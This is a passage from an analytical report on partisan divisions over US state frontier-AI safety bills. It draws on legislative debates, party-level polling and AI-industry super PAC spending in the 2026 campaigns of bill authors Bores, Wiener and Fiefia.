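Patterson then found a weakness in Wiener's argument that SB 1047 created less liability than developers already faced. Under ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs), anyone harmed by a model could try to sue its developer. By Wiener's account, only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047, and only after a catastrophe. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop the tort lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. Developers would therefore have faced the bill's narrower liability in addition to tort liability.

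Dixon, who had become vice chair by the SB 53 hearing, asked the most searching questions about the danger. She asked Wiener "What is the worst scenario" and whether his bill could prevent something that might "destroy the human race". Wiener described models that help people make weapons or shut down the banking system or the electric grid. Dixon did not dispute these examples but asked whether the people who would do such things "even care about following the law".

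Wiener had a partial answer to this common objection to safety rules. His bill regulated the companies that build the models, not the criminals who might use them, and a developer can make a model harder to misuse. Dixon pointed out that a dangerous developer might have less than $500 million in revenue and stay "under the radar". Wiener conceded that he was striking a balance, because stricter duties on small companies would have brought complaints about start-ups. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that the whistleblower protections would help the state learn about dangers a company tried to hide.

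Dixon also asked why the large platforms weren't taking a position on SB 53, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. A few minutes earlier, though, a lobbyist for Anthropic had told the committee that the company supported the bill. Trade groups representing Google and Meta were still asking for amendments.

Committee courtesy makes the debate look friendlier than it was. Members often praise an author's intentions before voting against the bill, so Hoover lost nothing by mentioning "inherent risks." Bauer-Kahan's account in June 2024 is better evidence because it also covered what she had heard outside the room. She said nobody had complained to her directly about SB 1047's definition of critical harm, which included weapons that cause mass casualties. Companies were fighting the rest of the bill so hard that they would presumably have attacked the definition too if they had thought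 legislators found it absurd.

Republicans in the sample also did not argue that California should leave the subject to Congress. Patterson doubted that Congress would ever act, which is closer to Wiener's view than to that of Sacks or Cruz. In Illinois, Curran objected that SB 315 did not say who could be an auditor, which was also an objection to the text of the bill. But both California hearings took place before Trump's executive order of December 2025, and a Republican there might have found it harder to take such positions afterward.

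### The Democrat who asked about waiting

Irwin, a Democrat who represented part of Ventura County, asked the question that came closest to doubting the risk. In June 2024 she told Wiener that many opponents thought the bill was "premature before the risks are known", then asked him, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

Wiener answered that legislators had waited to act on data privacy and social media until the harm was done. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, made the same argument, saying the state should not wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". Neither answer includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Both support acting early only if the burden of the early rules is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

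Irwin therefore asked what the safety tests would involve. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said they usually took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the tests would add less than 10 percent to that cost. His estimate didn't cover the legal risk, which worried CalChamber more. Painter said METR took no position on the bill.

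Irwin also had practical doubts. At that point, SB 1047 would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and she said that, in her experience with cybersecurity, people with the necessary skills were very hard to hire. Wiener agreed that the state would have to pay higher salaries. He later dropped the agency from the bill, but Irwin still voted against it. She voted for SB 53 the following year.

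She also asked whether "our previous colleague" in Congress was working on anything similar, meaning Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had served in the Assembly with her. Wiener said he had spoken with Obernolte and did not think Congress had anything specific under way. He called a uniform federal law "the ideal approach" and said Congress could override California if it passed a reasonable one. Two years later Obernolte helped write the federal bill that would have overridden California.

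In the June hearing, Irwin pressed Wiener at least as hard as the two Republicans did and asked about many of the same things. This exchange doesn't fit well with the idea that the parties held different beliefs about frontier safety.

### How sponsors described the danger

Wiener generally talked about his bills as modest measures rather than as protection against catastrophe. He opened the SB 1047 hearing by saying that the first of the bill's two purposes was "to support competition and innovation in AI". He went on to name nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but he described the regulation as light touch at least six times. He also listed the stricter ideas he had rejected: government licenses for models, lawsuits by private citizens, and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it acted reasonably.

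Wiener said even less about catastrophe when he presented SB 53. In his opening statement he covered computing thresholds, penalties and reporting rules, and said only that AI had "risks" the bill would help California "get ahead of". He named weapons and cyberattacks only after Dixon asked for the worst case. He then brought up chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". SB 53 had no child-safety duties, so he was using an example that his colleagues would already have heard about.

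Documents about the bills were more alarming than the debate. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the June hearing, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction". Patterson had read the committee's document and called it "a good analysis". A staff analysis of SB 53 on Digital Democracy, CalMatters' bill-tracking site, stated that a frontier model could "help cure disease or design the next pandemic". Senator Scott Wiener's press release after the Assembly vote, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, began with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime".

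Wiener probably changed his emphasis to suit the audience. A sponsor uses a press release to explain why a bill matters, but legislators who were hearing from worried companies needed reassurance about what it would cost.

In Utah, Fiefia instead based his argument on the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. "They wanted to send a message that they were first to market," he said of OpenAI, "and because of that, Adam is no longer here." His bill defined catastrophe the same way as SB 53, but the parts of his speech that UPR quotes don't mention weapons or loss of control. In Nebraska, Storer's arguments were about transparency and children.

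Differences between the bills, rather than between the parties, may explain why Republicans seemed to stress child protection while Democrats stressed light regulation. Fiefia's and Storer's bills contained duties to protect children, and Storer also told colleagues that her bill was light regulation, much as Wiener did. Fiefia may have said more about catastrophe than the coverage suggests, because a reporter summarizing a floor speech is likely to choose the story about a boy over a passage on computing thresholds.

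### Party labels in debate

No legislator in the sample called a frontier bill Democratic, Republican, liberal or "woke". Patterson came closest to an ideological objection with a joke about Al Gore and California regulating the early internet. The joke reflected a familiar conservative worry about regulation in general, which gives some support to the explanation based on party ideology, but he was describing California's habits rather than accusing Democrats.

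Bauer-Kahan praised CalCompute at the SB 53 hearing because it would make AI "more equitable". She was referring to who could afford computing power, not how a model should answer questions, though Sacks might have taken the word as a sign of the ideology he was complaining about. She spoke after the Republicans had finished their questions, and the committee voted soon afterward.

The most partisan statement by a sponsor was in writing. When SB 53 came before its first Senate committee in March 2025, Wiener's office supplied a statement for the staff analysis, which is also on Digital Democracy. It accused "the new federal Administration", meaning Trump's, of "shredding the guardrails meant to keep Americans safe". Three Republicans on that committee, including their party's leader in the Senate, still voted for the bill, which at that stage had no safety-plan duties and no registered opponents.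 They evidently found it harmless enough to support despite the statement.

Wiener also had a reason to claim Republican support, and his office called the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 "bipartisan" although only two Republicans voted for it.

Republicans in the same chamber were willing to attack bills on ideological grounds. On the night the Assembly passed SB 53, it also debated SB 63, another Wiener bill, which let Bay Area voters decide on a sales tax for public transit. According to CalMatters, Carl DeMaio called the transit system "failed and dysfunctional" and state aid to it a "bailout", and said supporters were counting on voters "being duped into raising taxes". DeMaio also voted against SB 53. Members tend to be blunter on the floor than in committee, so the comparison isn't exact, but the questions Dixon and Patterson asked about SB 53 the day before sound like they came from legislators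 who had not settled on a party line.

In Utah, the open talk of political agendas came from outside the legislature, starting with the White House memo against HB 286. UPR reported that the advocacy group Parents RISE! responded with a letter to state officials that blamed "unelected officials in D.C." for trying to kill the bill. UPR does not quote Majority Leader Casey Snider giving any argument when he moved to put the bill on hold.

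Utah's first generative AI law, debated in 2024, made companies disclose when people were dealing with an AI system. It did not regulate frontier developers. In the debate, the Democrat Joel Briscoe called the bill "forward-looking legislation", which shows that a Democrat in a Republican-run legislature could support AI rules without treating them as a Republican project.

### Votes without speeches

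Members' comments in committee were a poor predictor of their votes. Dixon sounded unsure about SB 53, and her record is consistent with that. She voted for it in the privacy committee in July, did not vote in the appropriations committee in August, and voted for it on the floor in September. Patterson was just as polite but did not vote for it in the privacy committee in July or on the floor.

Most legislators left no explanation of their votes. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly privacy committee spent 55 minutes on that bill, but the three floor debates lasted 21 minutes in total, 15 in the Assembly and six in the Senate. Nine senators voted no on the final text after a two-minute discussion, which left little time for anyone to give reasons after the author presented the bill.

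California legislators routinely vote against bills without speaking in debate. During the floor session in which SB 53 passed, 17 Assembly members voted against a wildfire safety bill after only the Democrat presenting it had spoken, according to CalMatters. Members' silence on a frontier AI bill is therefore not evidence that they were hiding their views or had none.

The New York Senate can pass a bill without a speech from anyone, including its sponsor. The clerk reads the bill's number and last section and then calls the roll, unless a senator says "Lay it aside", which sets the bill apart for debate. In the official transcript for the day of the RAISE Act vote, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), five of the first seven bills called from the calendar passed without any senator discussing their contents. Anthony Palumbo, one of the RAISE Act's two Republican sponsors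 in the Senate, laid the other two aside. Fourteen senators voted against one of the five bills, and the transcript lists their names but doesn't record their reasons.

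## What Republican and Democratic voters told pollsters

Legislators who vote without speaking may be following the voters in their party. If so, Democratic and Republican voters should be about as far apart on frontier bills as their legislators are. The party gap in polls can be calculated the same way as the gap in legislative votes, with unsure respondents treated like legislators who did not vote.

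### Polls on SB 1047

More polls asked about SB 1047 than about any other bill. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) polled 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May 2024. The question described the bill's main duties without naming it. Companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests revealed a risk of catastrophe, or the attorney general could hold them accountable. The question mentioned no costs or objections, and 77 percent of respondents supported the proposal.

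The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter rules for AI, polled about 1,000 Californians three times in 2024. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), conducted on 9 July, presented arguments from both sides, including opponents' arguments that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. It found 59 percent in support and 20 percent opposed. AIPI's *Poll* of 4–5 August found 65 percent support for the bill as then written.

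Critics had complained about the wording of such polls, so AIPI wrote its third set of questions with one of those critics, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of voters polled on 13–14 September supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

| Date in 2024 | Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
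|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Duties only | 82% | 73% | 73% | 9 |
| 9 July | Duties and arguments from both sides | 71% | 51% | 44% | 27 |
| 4–5 August | Bill as then written | 72% | 62% | 57% | 15 |
| 13–14 September | Duties and arguments from both sides, written with a critic | 68% | 58% | 53% | 15 |

The fall from 27 points in July to 15 in August may not be real. The July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points for the whole sample, and the margin is larger for each party. If the sample included about 450 Democrats and 250 Republicans, the margins would be about 7.8 and 10.4 points, and the margin for the gap would be:

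√(7.8² + 10.4²) = 13 points

The true gap in July could therefore have been anywhere from 14 to 40 points.

Two other polls gave no results by party. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) covered 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. The group, which co-sponsored the bill, called the support bipartisan. The other poll found that more Californians opposed the bill than supported it.

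### How wording changed the result

The firm Bold Decision conducted that poll, surveying 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024. Rosenblatt (2024) reports in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28 percent supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. His memo does not name a client. Just before the Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with a similar result, which was probably this one.

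Its question listed the bill's costs, while the May question listed developers' duties:

| Content of the question | Duties listed, May 2024 | Costs listed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests and safeguards | Creates a state agency to determine how companies can develop models |
| Danger | Biological weapons, damage to the power grid or financial system | None mentioned |
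| Penalties | Attorney general could hold companies accountable | Small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars |
| Side effects | None mentioned | Companies might leave, taking jobs and investment |
| Support | 77% | 28% |

Support differed by 49 points in polls taken less than three months apart. Part of the gap arose because Bold Decision offered a "neutral" option, which 26 percent chose. But excluding those respondents raises support only from 28 to 38 percent. In the preceding question, Bold Decision had also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

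Neither question was a fair summary. Because of SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, very few small start-ups could have faced those fines. The May question left out most of what companies disliked. Support was about 60 percent in the two polls that gave both sides' arguments. That figure is probably a better guide to how voters would have reacted after hearing a real campaign.

### What the parties disagreed about

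Bold Decision did not publish results by party, so its poll can't show whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently to talk of costs. AIPI's July poll is more useful here because AIPI asked the same people about separate parts of SB 1047.

| Provision or opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut models down in an emergency | 79% | 70% | 9 |
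| Developers must test large models for catastrophic capabilities | 75% | 59% | 16 |
| Developers are liable for catastrophic harm | 80% | 63% | 17 |
| The state should create a Frontier Model Division | 68% | 36% | 32 |
| California should lead on regulating AI | 71% | 38% | 33 |

Most Republican voters supported the safety duties, including liability, one of the provisions companies fought hardest. They were much less enthusiastic about a new state agency or California taking the lead. Republican legislators took a similar position in debate, questioning the remedy more than the risk. The poll results also support a limited version of the ideology explanation, in which the parties disagree about government more than about AI.

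In an April 2025 poll, 56 percent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and levels of apprehension were similar among Republicans and Democrats, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Massachusetts

The closest thing to a poll on SB 53 is the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), for which YouGov surveyed 1,601 California adults between 27 June and 24 July 2025. In that survey, 86 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans supported a state policy to protect whistleblowers at technology companies who report illegal uses of AI, though Democrats were more likely to support it strongly.

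Overall, 77 percent agreed that government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan to prevent harm. This is similar to SB 53's main requirement, but the published figure isn't broken down by party. Voters split by party on a public computing cluster like CalCompute, which 56 percent of Democrats supported and 42 percent of Republicans opposed. As in the 2024 poll, Republicans were more comfortable with requirements for companies than with a new public program.

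In New York, Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025. Shelter (2025) reports in *NEW POLL* that 84 percent supported the RAISE Act and 8 percent opposed it. Support was 87 percent among Democrats, 82 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among unaffiliated voters. Shelter runs Beacon and has long polled for the campaign arm of New York's Assembly Democrats. His article appeared as sponsored content three days before the legislature voted, and in it he told legislators that voters would reward them for supporting the bill. He described the act as requiring safety tests and safeguards, in terms similar to the May 2024 question about SB 1047, but did not give the question's exact wording.

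In a July 2026 poll that Anthropic paid for, the MassINC Polling Group found that 75 percent of Massachusetts respondents supported a bill with safety frameworks for major developers and a commission to consider rules such as outside audits. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that Republicans were "less supportive" of the individual regulations but does not give the size of the difference.

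### Polls in Utah

The Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which both promoted Doug Fiefia's HB 286, commissioned a Utah poll from Public Opinion Strategies in January 2026. Pollsters asked voters, in Utah Policy's paraphrase, whether AI developers should have to adopt safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that support was 91 percent in both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

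A question that combines catastrophic risk with protecting children can't show how many people would support measures against catastrophic risk alone. But the poll also found that 61 percent of Utah voters opposed President Trump's order against state AI laws (Deseret News, 2026). In a state as Republican as Utah, many of those voters must have been Republicans.

A poll from another sponsor found lower support but similarly little division between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of 6,200 American voters, more than 500 of them in Utah. Among the Utah respondents, 68 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported states' right to regulate AI.

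The Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, was more skeptical of new laws. It polled 1,147 voters with Y2 Analytics from 27 January to 9 February 2026. Monson (2026) reports in *Utah & AI* that between 73 and 87 percent supported some regulation of AI in every area he tested except family life. But voters thought parents, technology companies and schools should all be more responsible for children's safety with AI than state and federal governments. Republicans were more likely to name parents and schools, and Democrats to name companies and the federal government.

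Monson concluded that Utah should set general guidelines and leave parents in charge. His results suggest that an opponent could have reduced Republican support for HB 286 by describing it as government taking over a parent's job. They do not show that voters would have rejected the bill, because it placed its duties on companies, which voters ranked second.

### Polls on federal preemption

Voters in both parties opposed the ten-year moratorium of 2025. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed it. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent.

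In June 2025 YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about the moratorium. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that Harris voters opposed it by 65 to 14 percent and Trump voters by 44 to 23 percent. A third of Trump voters were unsure, so Republican leaders might still have persuaded them. In November, Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* again reported 3-to-1 opposition, this time to adding preemption to the defense bill.

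The progressive group Demand Progress (2025) used a party label in its December poll, describing a preemption bill as "primarily being proposed by Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". It then asked self-described Democrats what their leaders should do. Seventy percent wanted them to oppose the bill and 15 percent wanted them to support it. The group's press release, *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, also claimed that 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. But only self-described Democrats answered that question, so the figure is little evidence of what independents think.

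In May 2026 the pollster PPP surveyed the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who were drafting a preemption bill together. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents in Obernolte's Republican district and 63 percent in Trahan's Democratic district opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk. The wording favored that answer, since few people like weakening protection against a catastrophe.

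### The November 2026 exit polls

Exit polls in the midterm elections were mostly about data centers. In NBC's poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues describe the same result as about "AI and data centers". The published reports do not break the result down by party.

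CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area. But a voter can object to a data center because of the power and water it uses without having any view on safety plans for frontier models.

### Who paid for the polls

Most of the polls' sponsors wanted a particular result. AIPI says its mission includes pressing lawmakers to act, and Encode used the Utah results in a mass-texting campaign to support HB 286, the Washington Examiner reported. The polls on preemption came from both conservative and progressive groups, but all of those groups opposed preemption, so the agreement among their polls is weaker evidence than it seems.

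The September 2024 poll is the best check on this bias because Ball, a critic, helped write its questions. If the institute's earlier questions had inflated support for SB 1047, support should have fallen in this poll. Instead, overall support was 62 percent, compared with 59 percent in July, and Republican support was 53 percent, compared with 44 percent. The poll may still have flaws, but it is hard to dismiss as one side's work.

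The Carnegie survey is also fairly independent. Its researchers chose the questions themselves, although the Omidyar Network, which paid for the survey, had been Encode's main funder.

### How firm the opinions were

None of these polls reports how many voters had heard of the bill before the pollster described it. Bold Decision found that 87 percent of Californians had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but they may have heard news about ChatGPT rather than the bill. In July 2024, 38 percent of respondents were unsure how their legislators should vote on SB 1047, even after reading arguments from both sides. Almost half said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their vote. In the Carnegie survey, 38 percent put AI-assisted weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72 percent for privacy.

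People with weak opinions can change them when they learn which politicians are on each side. The September 2024 poll also named prominent supporters, including Elon Musk, and prominent opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, and asked voters which side they agreed with. Fifty percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans sided with the supporters. On the main question, support had been 18 points higher among Democrats and six points higher among Republicans. The two questions aren't identical, but the larger drop among Democrats suggests that some were following Pelosi and other Democrats they trusted.

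In 2024 those signals crossed party lines. The gap between Republican and Democratic voters might be much wider if a poll question placed Trump on one side of a frontier bill and leading Democrats on the other. The existing polls therefore can't show that voters would keep agreeing if the national parties took opposite positions.

### Voters compared with their legislators

| Bill | Gap among voters | Gap among legislators |
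|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 9 to 27 | 62 in the Assembly |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 2, on whistleblower protection only | 72 in the Assembly |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | 5 | 41 in the Assembly, −5 in the Senate |
| HB 286, Utah, 2026 | 0 | No floor vote |

In California, even the widest partisan gap among voters was less than half the gap in the Assembly. Unsure voters don't explain the difference, because excluding them from the July 2024 poll raises the gap only to 31 points, compared with 69 points among Assembly members who voted aye or no. New York's Assembly was also more divided than the state's voters, while its Senate was about as united as they were.

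California's Assembly Republicans were therefore not simply reflecting their party's voters, and may have been responding to lobbyists or to the details of the bills. Opposing SB 1047 carried little risk with their own voters. In the July 2024 poll, 30 percent of Republicans said a legislator's support for the bill would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, and 25 percent said it would make them more likely to vote against that legislator.

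It is harder to say whether the gap between the parties' voters has changed since 2024, because no pollster has repeated the same question. The most similar questions, which described a bill's duties without any objections, produced gaps of nine points in California in May 2024, five in New York a year later and zero in Utah in January 2026. Differences between the states and the questions could explain that decline, so it is not good evidence that the parties' voters have moved closer together. But there is no sign that they had moved apart by January 2026, a month after Trump signed his order.

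## Campaign money and the bill authors who ran for office

Three legislators who wrote frontier bills ran for higher office in 2026. Alex Bores (New York's RAISE Act) and Scott Wiener (both of California's frontier bills) ran for Congress as Democrats. Doug Fiefia (Utah's HB 286) ran for the state senate as a Republican. Bores lost, and the other two won.

Each of them had to beat someone from his own party. Bores and Fiefia ran in contested primaries, and Wiener faced another Democrat in November because California sends the top two primary finishers to the general election regardless of party. The results can therefore show whether writing a frontier bill seriously hurts a candidate within his own party, but not whether voters would choose a bill's Democratic author over a Republican. Fiefia's race is the most useful for this because Republican primary voters could be expected to punish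 a Republican for writing a bill they see as Democratic.

AI companies' backers could also make authorship costly by spending against the authors, whatever their party.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them.

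| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were behind the $100 million effort, and that it would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have since given it $50 million, and Brockman and his wife $25 million, according to Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker, *Leading the Future*. In October 2026 the network added another committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers.

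The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the crypto industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, then using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules and help friendly ones in both parties.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs its Democratic arm, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart of Utah runs its Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

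The frequent news reports that Anthropic partly funds these committees are only loosely accurate. Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit, Public First Action, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from using that money on elections. Federal filings collected in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) show that $15.4 million of the $20.7 million the committee had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action. Most of the committee's money therefore came from donors whose names are not public, and Anthropic was not among them if the group kept to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic may still have helped indirectly, by covering costs that other donors would otherwise have paid. Its employees can also give as individuals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave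 Public First $1 million.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the group supports politicians who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In practice, that means federal preemption. Public First wants stricter oversight of AI companies and more transparency from them. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office notes that both networks accept some safety rules and agree on protecting children online. They differ most over preemption, though their positions on it are not completely opposed.

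### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future entered the race for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, in November 2025. Bores was the only candidate it opposed in the election cycle. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group had fought his original RAISE Act and then accepted the amended version, but still called his views extreme.

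Its ads instead criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for accepting donations from Palantir employees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores says he left the company because of its work on immigration enforcement. The attack was odd because one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. The choice of attack suggests that the group did not expect Democratic voters to oppose Bores for writing an AI safety law.

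Other donors then came to Bores's defense:

| Committee | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million |

The figure for Think Big comes from filings up to 1 December, as reported in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funded You Can Push Back. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. A group of AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement backed DREAM NYC. The three committees spent a total of $20.8 million supporting Bores, about two and a half times what Think Big spent against him.

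Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a federal filing of 10 June, shows that the committee had spent $3.9 million on the race so far. It therefore spent roughly three-quarters of its money in the last two weeks, when it had little time to change voters' minds.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member, by about 39 to 35 percent with 87 percent of the votes counted. The attack did not visibly reduce Bores's support. An April poll had him nine points behind, while polls in May had the candidates within four points. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so some of Bores's gain probably came from the decline of other candidates.

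The result is also a poor measure of how Democrats feel about frontier bills, because Lasher supported the RAISE Act too. Brown and colleagues do not say whether he was one of its sponsors. Six days before the primary, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. He has also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, which AI investors are unlikely to want.

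Leading the Future's $8 million did little to win it a friendlier vote in Congress, if that was its aim. It may have cared more about deterring other legislators. Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and politicians took that as a warning. A state legislator considering writing a frontier bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in attack ads, but also that Bores attracted far more money than his opponents spent against him.

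The campaign also cost Leading the Future a further $25 million donation from Brockman, who backed out after OpenAI's employees objected to the group's role in the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

### Scott Wiener in California

Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. His opponent, Connie Chan of the city's Board of Supervisors, conceded on 4 November. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* cites an Associated Press count that had him ahead 55.5 to 44.5 percent with 57 percent of ballots counted. Those figures probably overstate his final margin, since Chan said she expected it "to narrow significantly".

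Only one of the two AI networks spent money in the race. Public First Action put another $3 million behind Wiener in mid-October, according to Zhou's (2026) *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, says the money went to a separate committee supporting him. This is why Wiener does not appear in the filings for Public First's Democratic arm. Think Big's filings list no spending for or against either candidate.

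Leading the Future did not target Wiener, though he would have been an obvious choice if the network had consistently punished legislators who wrote frontier bills. He had written SB 53, the model for Bores's amended law, and SB 1047, which was much stricter than either. One possible reason is that Chan had also called for regulation, as Mission Local (2026) reported, but Lasher's support for the RAISE Act had not kept the network out of New York. Another is that the backlash over Bores had made the network more cautious by the autumn. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by 29 October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

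Scott Wiener treated his AI law as an asset. His campaign's *Tech Policy* calls him the first American legislator to prove that he could "take on Big Tech" and pass broad AI rules. The law also helped him raise money. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns by the end of March, and Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* names Bores and Wiener among the candidates they favored. Direct donations give a candidate more flexibility than a super PAC's ads because his own staff decide how to spend the money.

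Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed Chan in May, but neither explanation given for the endorsement involves AI. Pelosi cited her long record of supporting women for office. CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes* reports that many people saw the endorsement as a rebuke to Wiener for entering the race before Pelosi had announced her retirement.

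### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent in a Republican primary on 23 June, Broadband Breakfast reported. The vote came four months after the White House memo against HB 286 and a week after Fiefia signed the legislators' letter against federal preemption.

There is no good evidence that AI decided the race. Fiefia had other achievements to run on, including the Utah Digital Choice Act, a 2025 law that requires social media companies to let users move their data to rival services. Federal filings do not cover state legislative races, so they can't show whether donors with an interest in AI took part.

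Fiefia's margin is still informative, because about one in five voters would have had to switch to McCay for him to lose. If the bill and the White House's opposition to it lost him votes, they lost him far fewer than that. HB 286 failed after the White House opposed it, but Fiefia did not lose his seat or his prospects over it. This fits the view that pressure from Washington works on Republican leaders more than on Republican voters, although one legislative district in Utah is a very small sample.

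### How the networks divided their money between the parties

The next table shows what the networks spent for and against candidates for Congress. The Leading the Future figures come from Citation Needed's November data. The Public First figures are the sum of Transformer's figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC and those in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Network | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Democrats | Against Republicans |
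|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $10.3 million | $18.8 million | $8.2 million | None |
| Leading the Future, without the Bores race | $10.3 million | $18.8 million | None | None |
| Public First | $17.9 million | $7.0 million | None | $1.4 million |
| Public First, without the Bores race | $2.9 million | $7.0 million | None | $1.4 million |

The full totals suggest a Republican network fighting a Democratic one largely because of a single primary, the Bores race. Without that race, Republicans received 65 percent of the money that Leading the Future spent in support of candidates and 71 percent of what Public First spent. The table leaves out the $3 million for Wiener because it was a transfer. Including it lowers the Republican share of Public First's spending to about 55 percent.

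Leading the Future's preference for Republicans is also due in large part to one race. It spent $5.2 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the largest bet by AI super PACs in the general election. Earlier in the year, the network had funded its two arms equally, sending each $5 million in the first quarter (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Axios, 2026) and $10 million in the second (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Axios, 2026).

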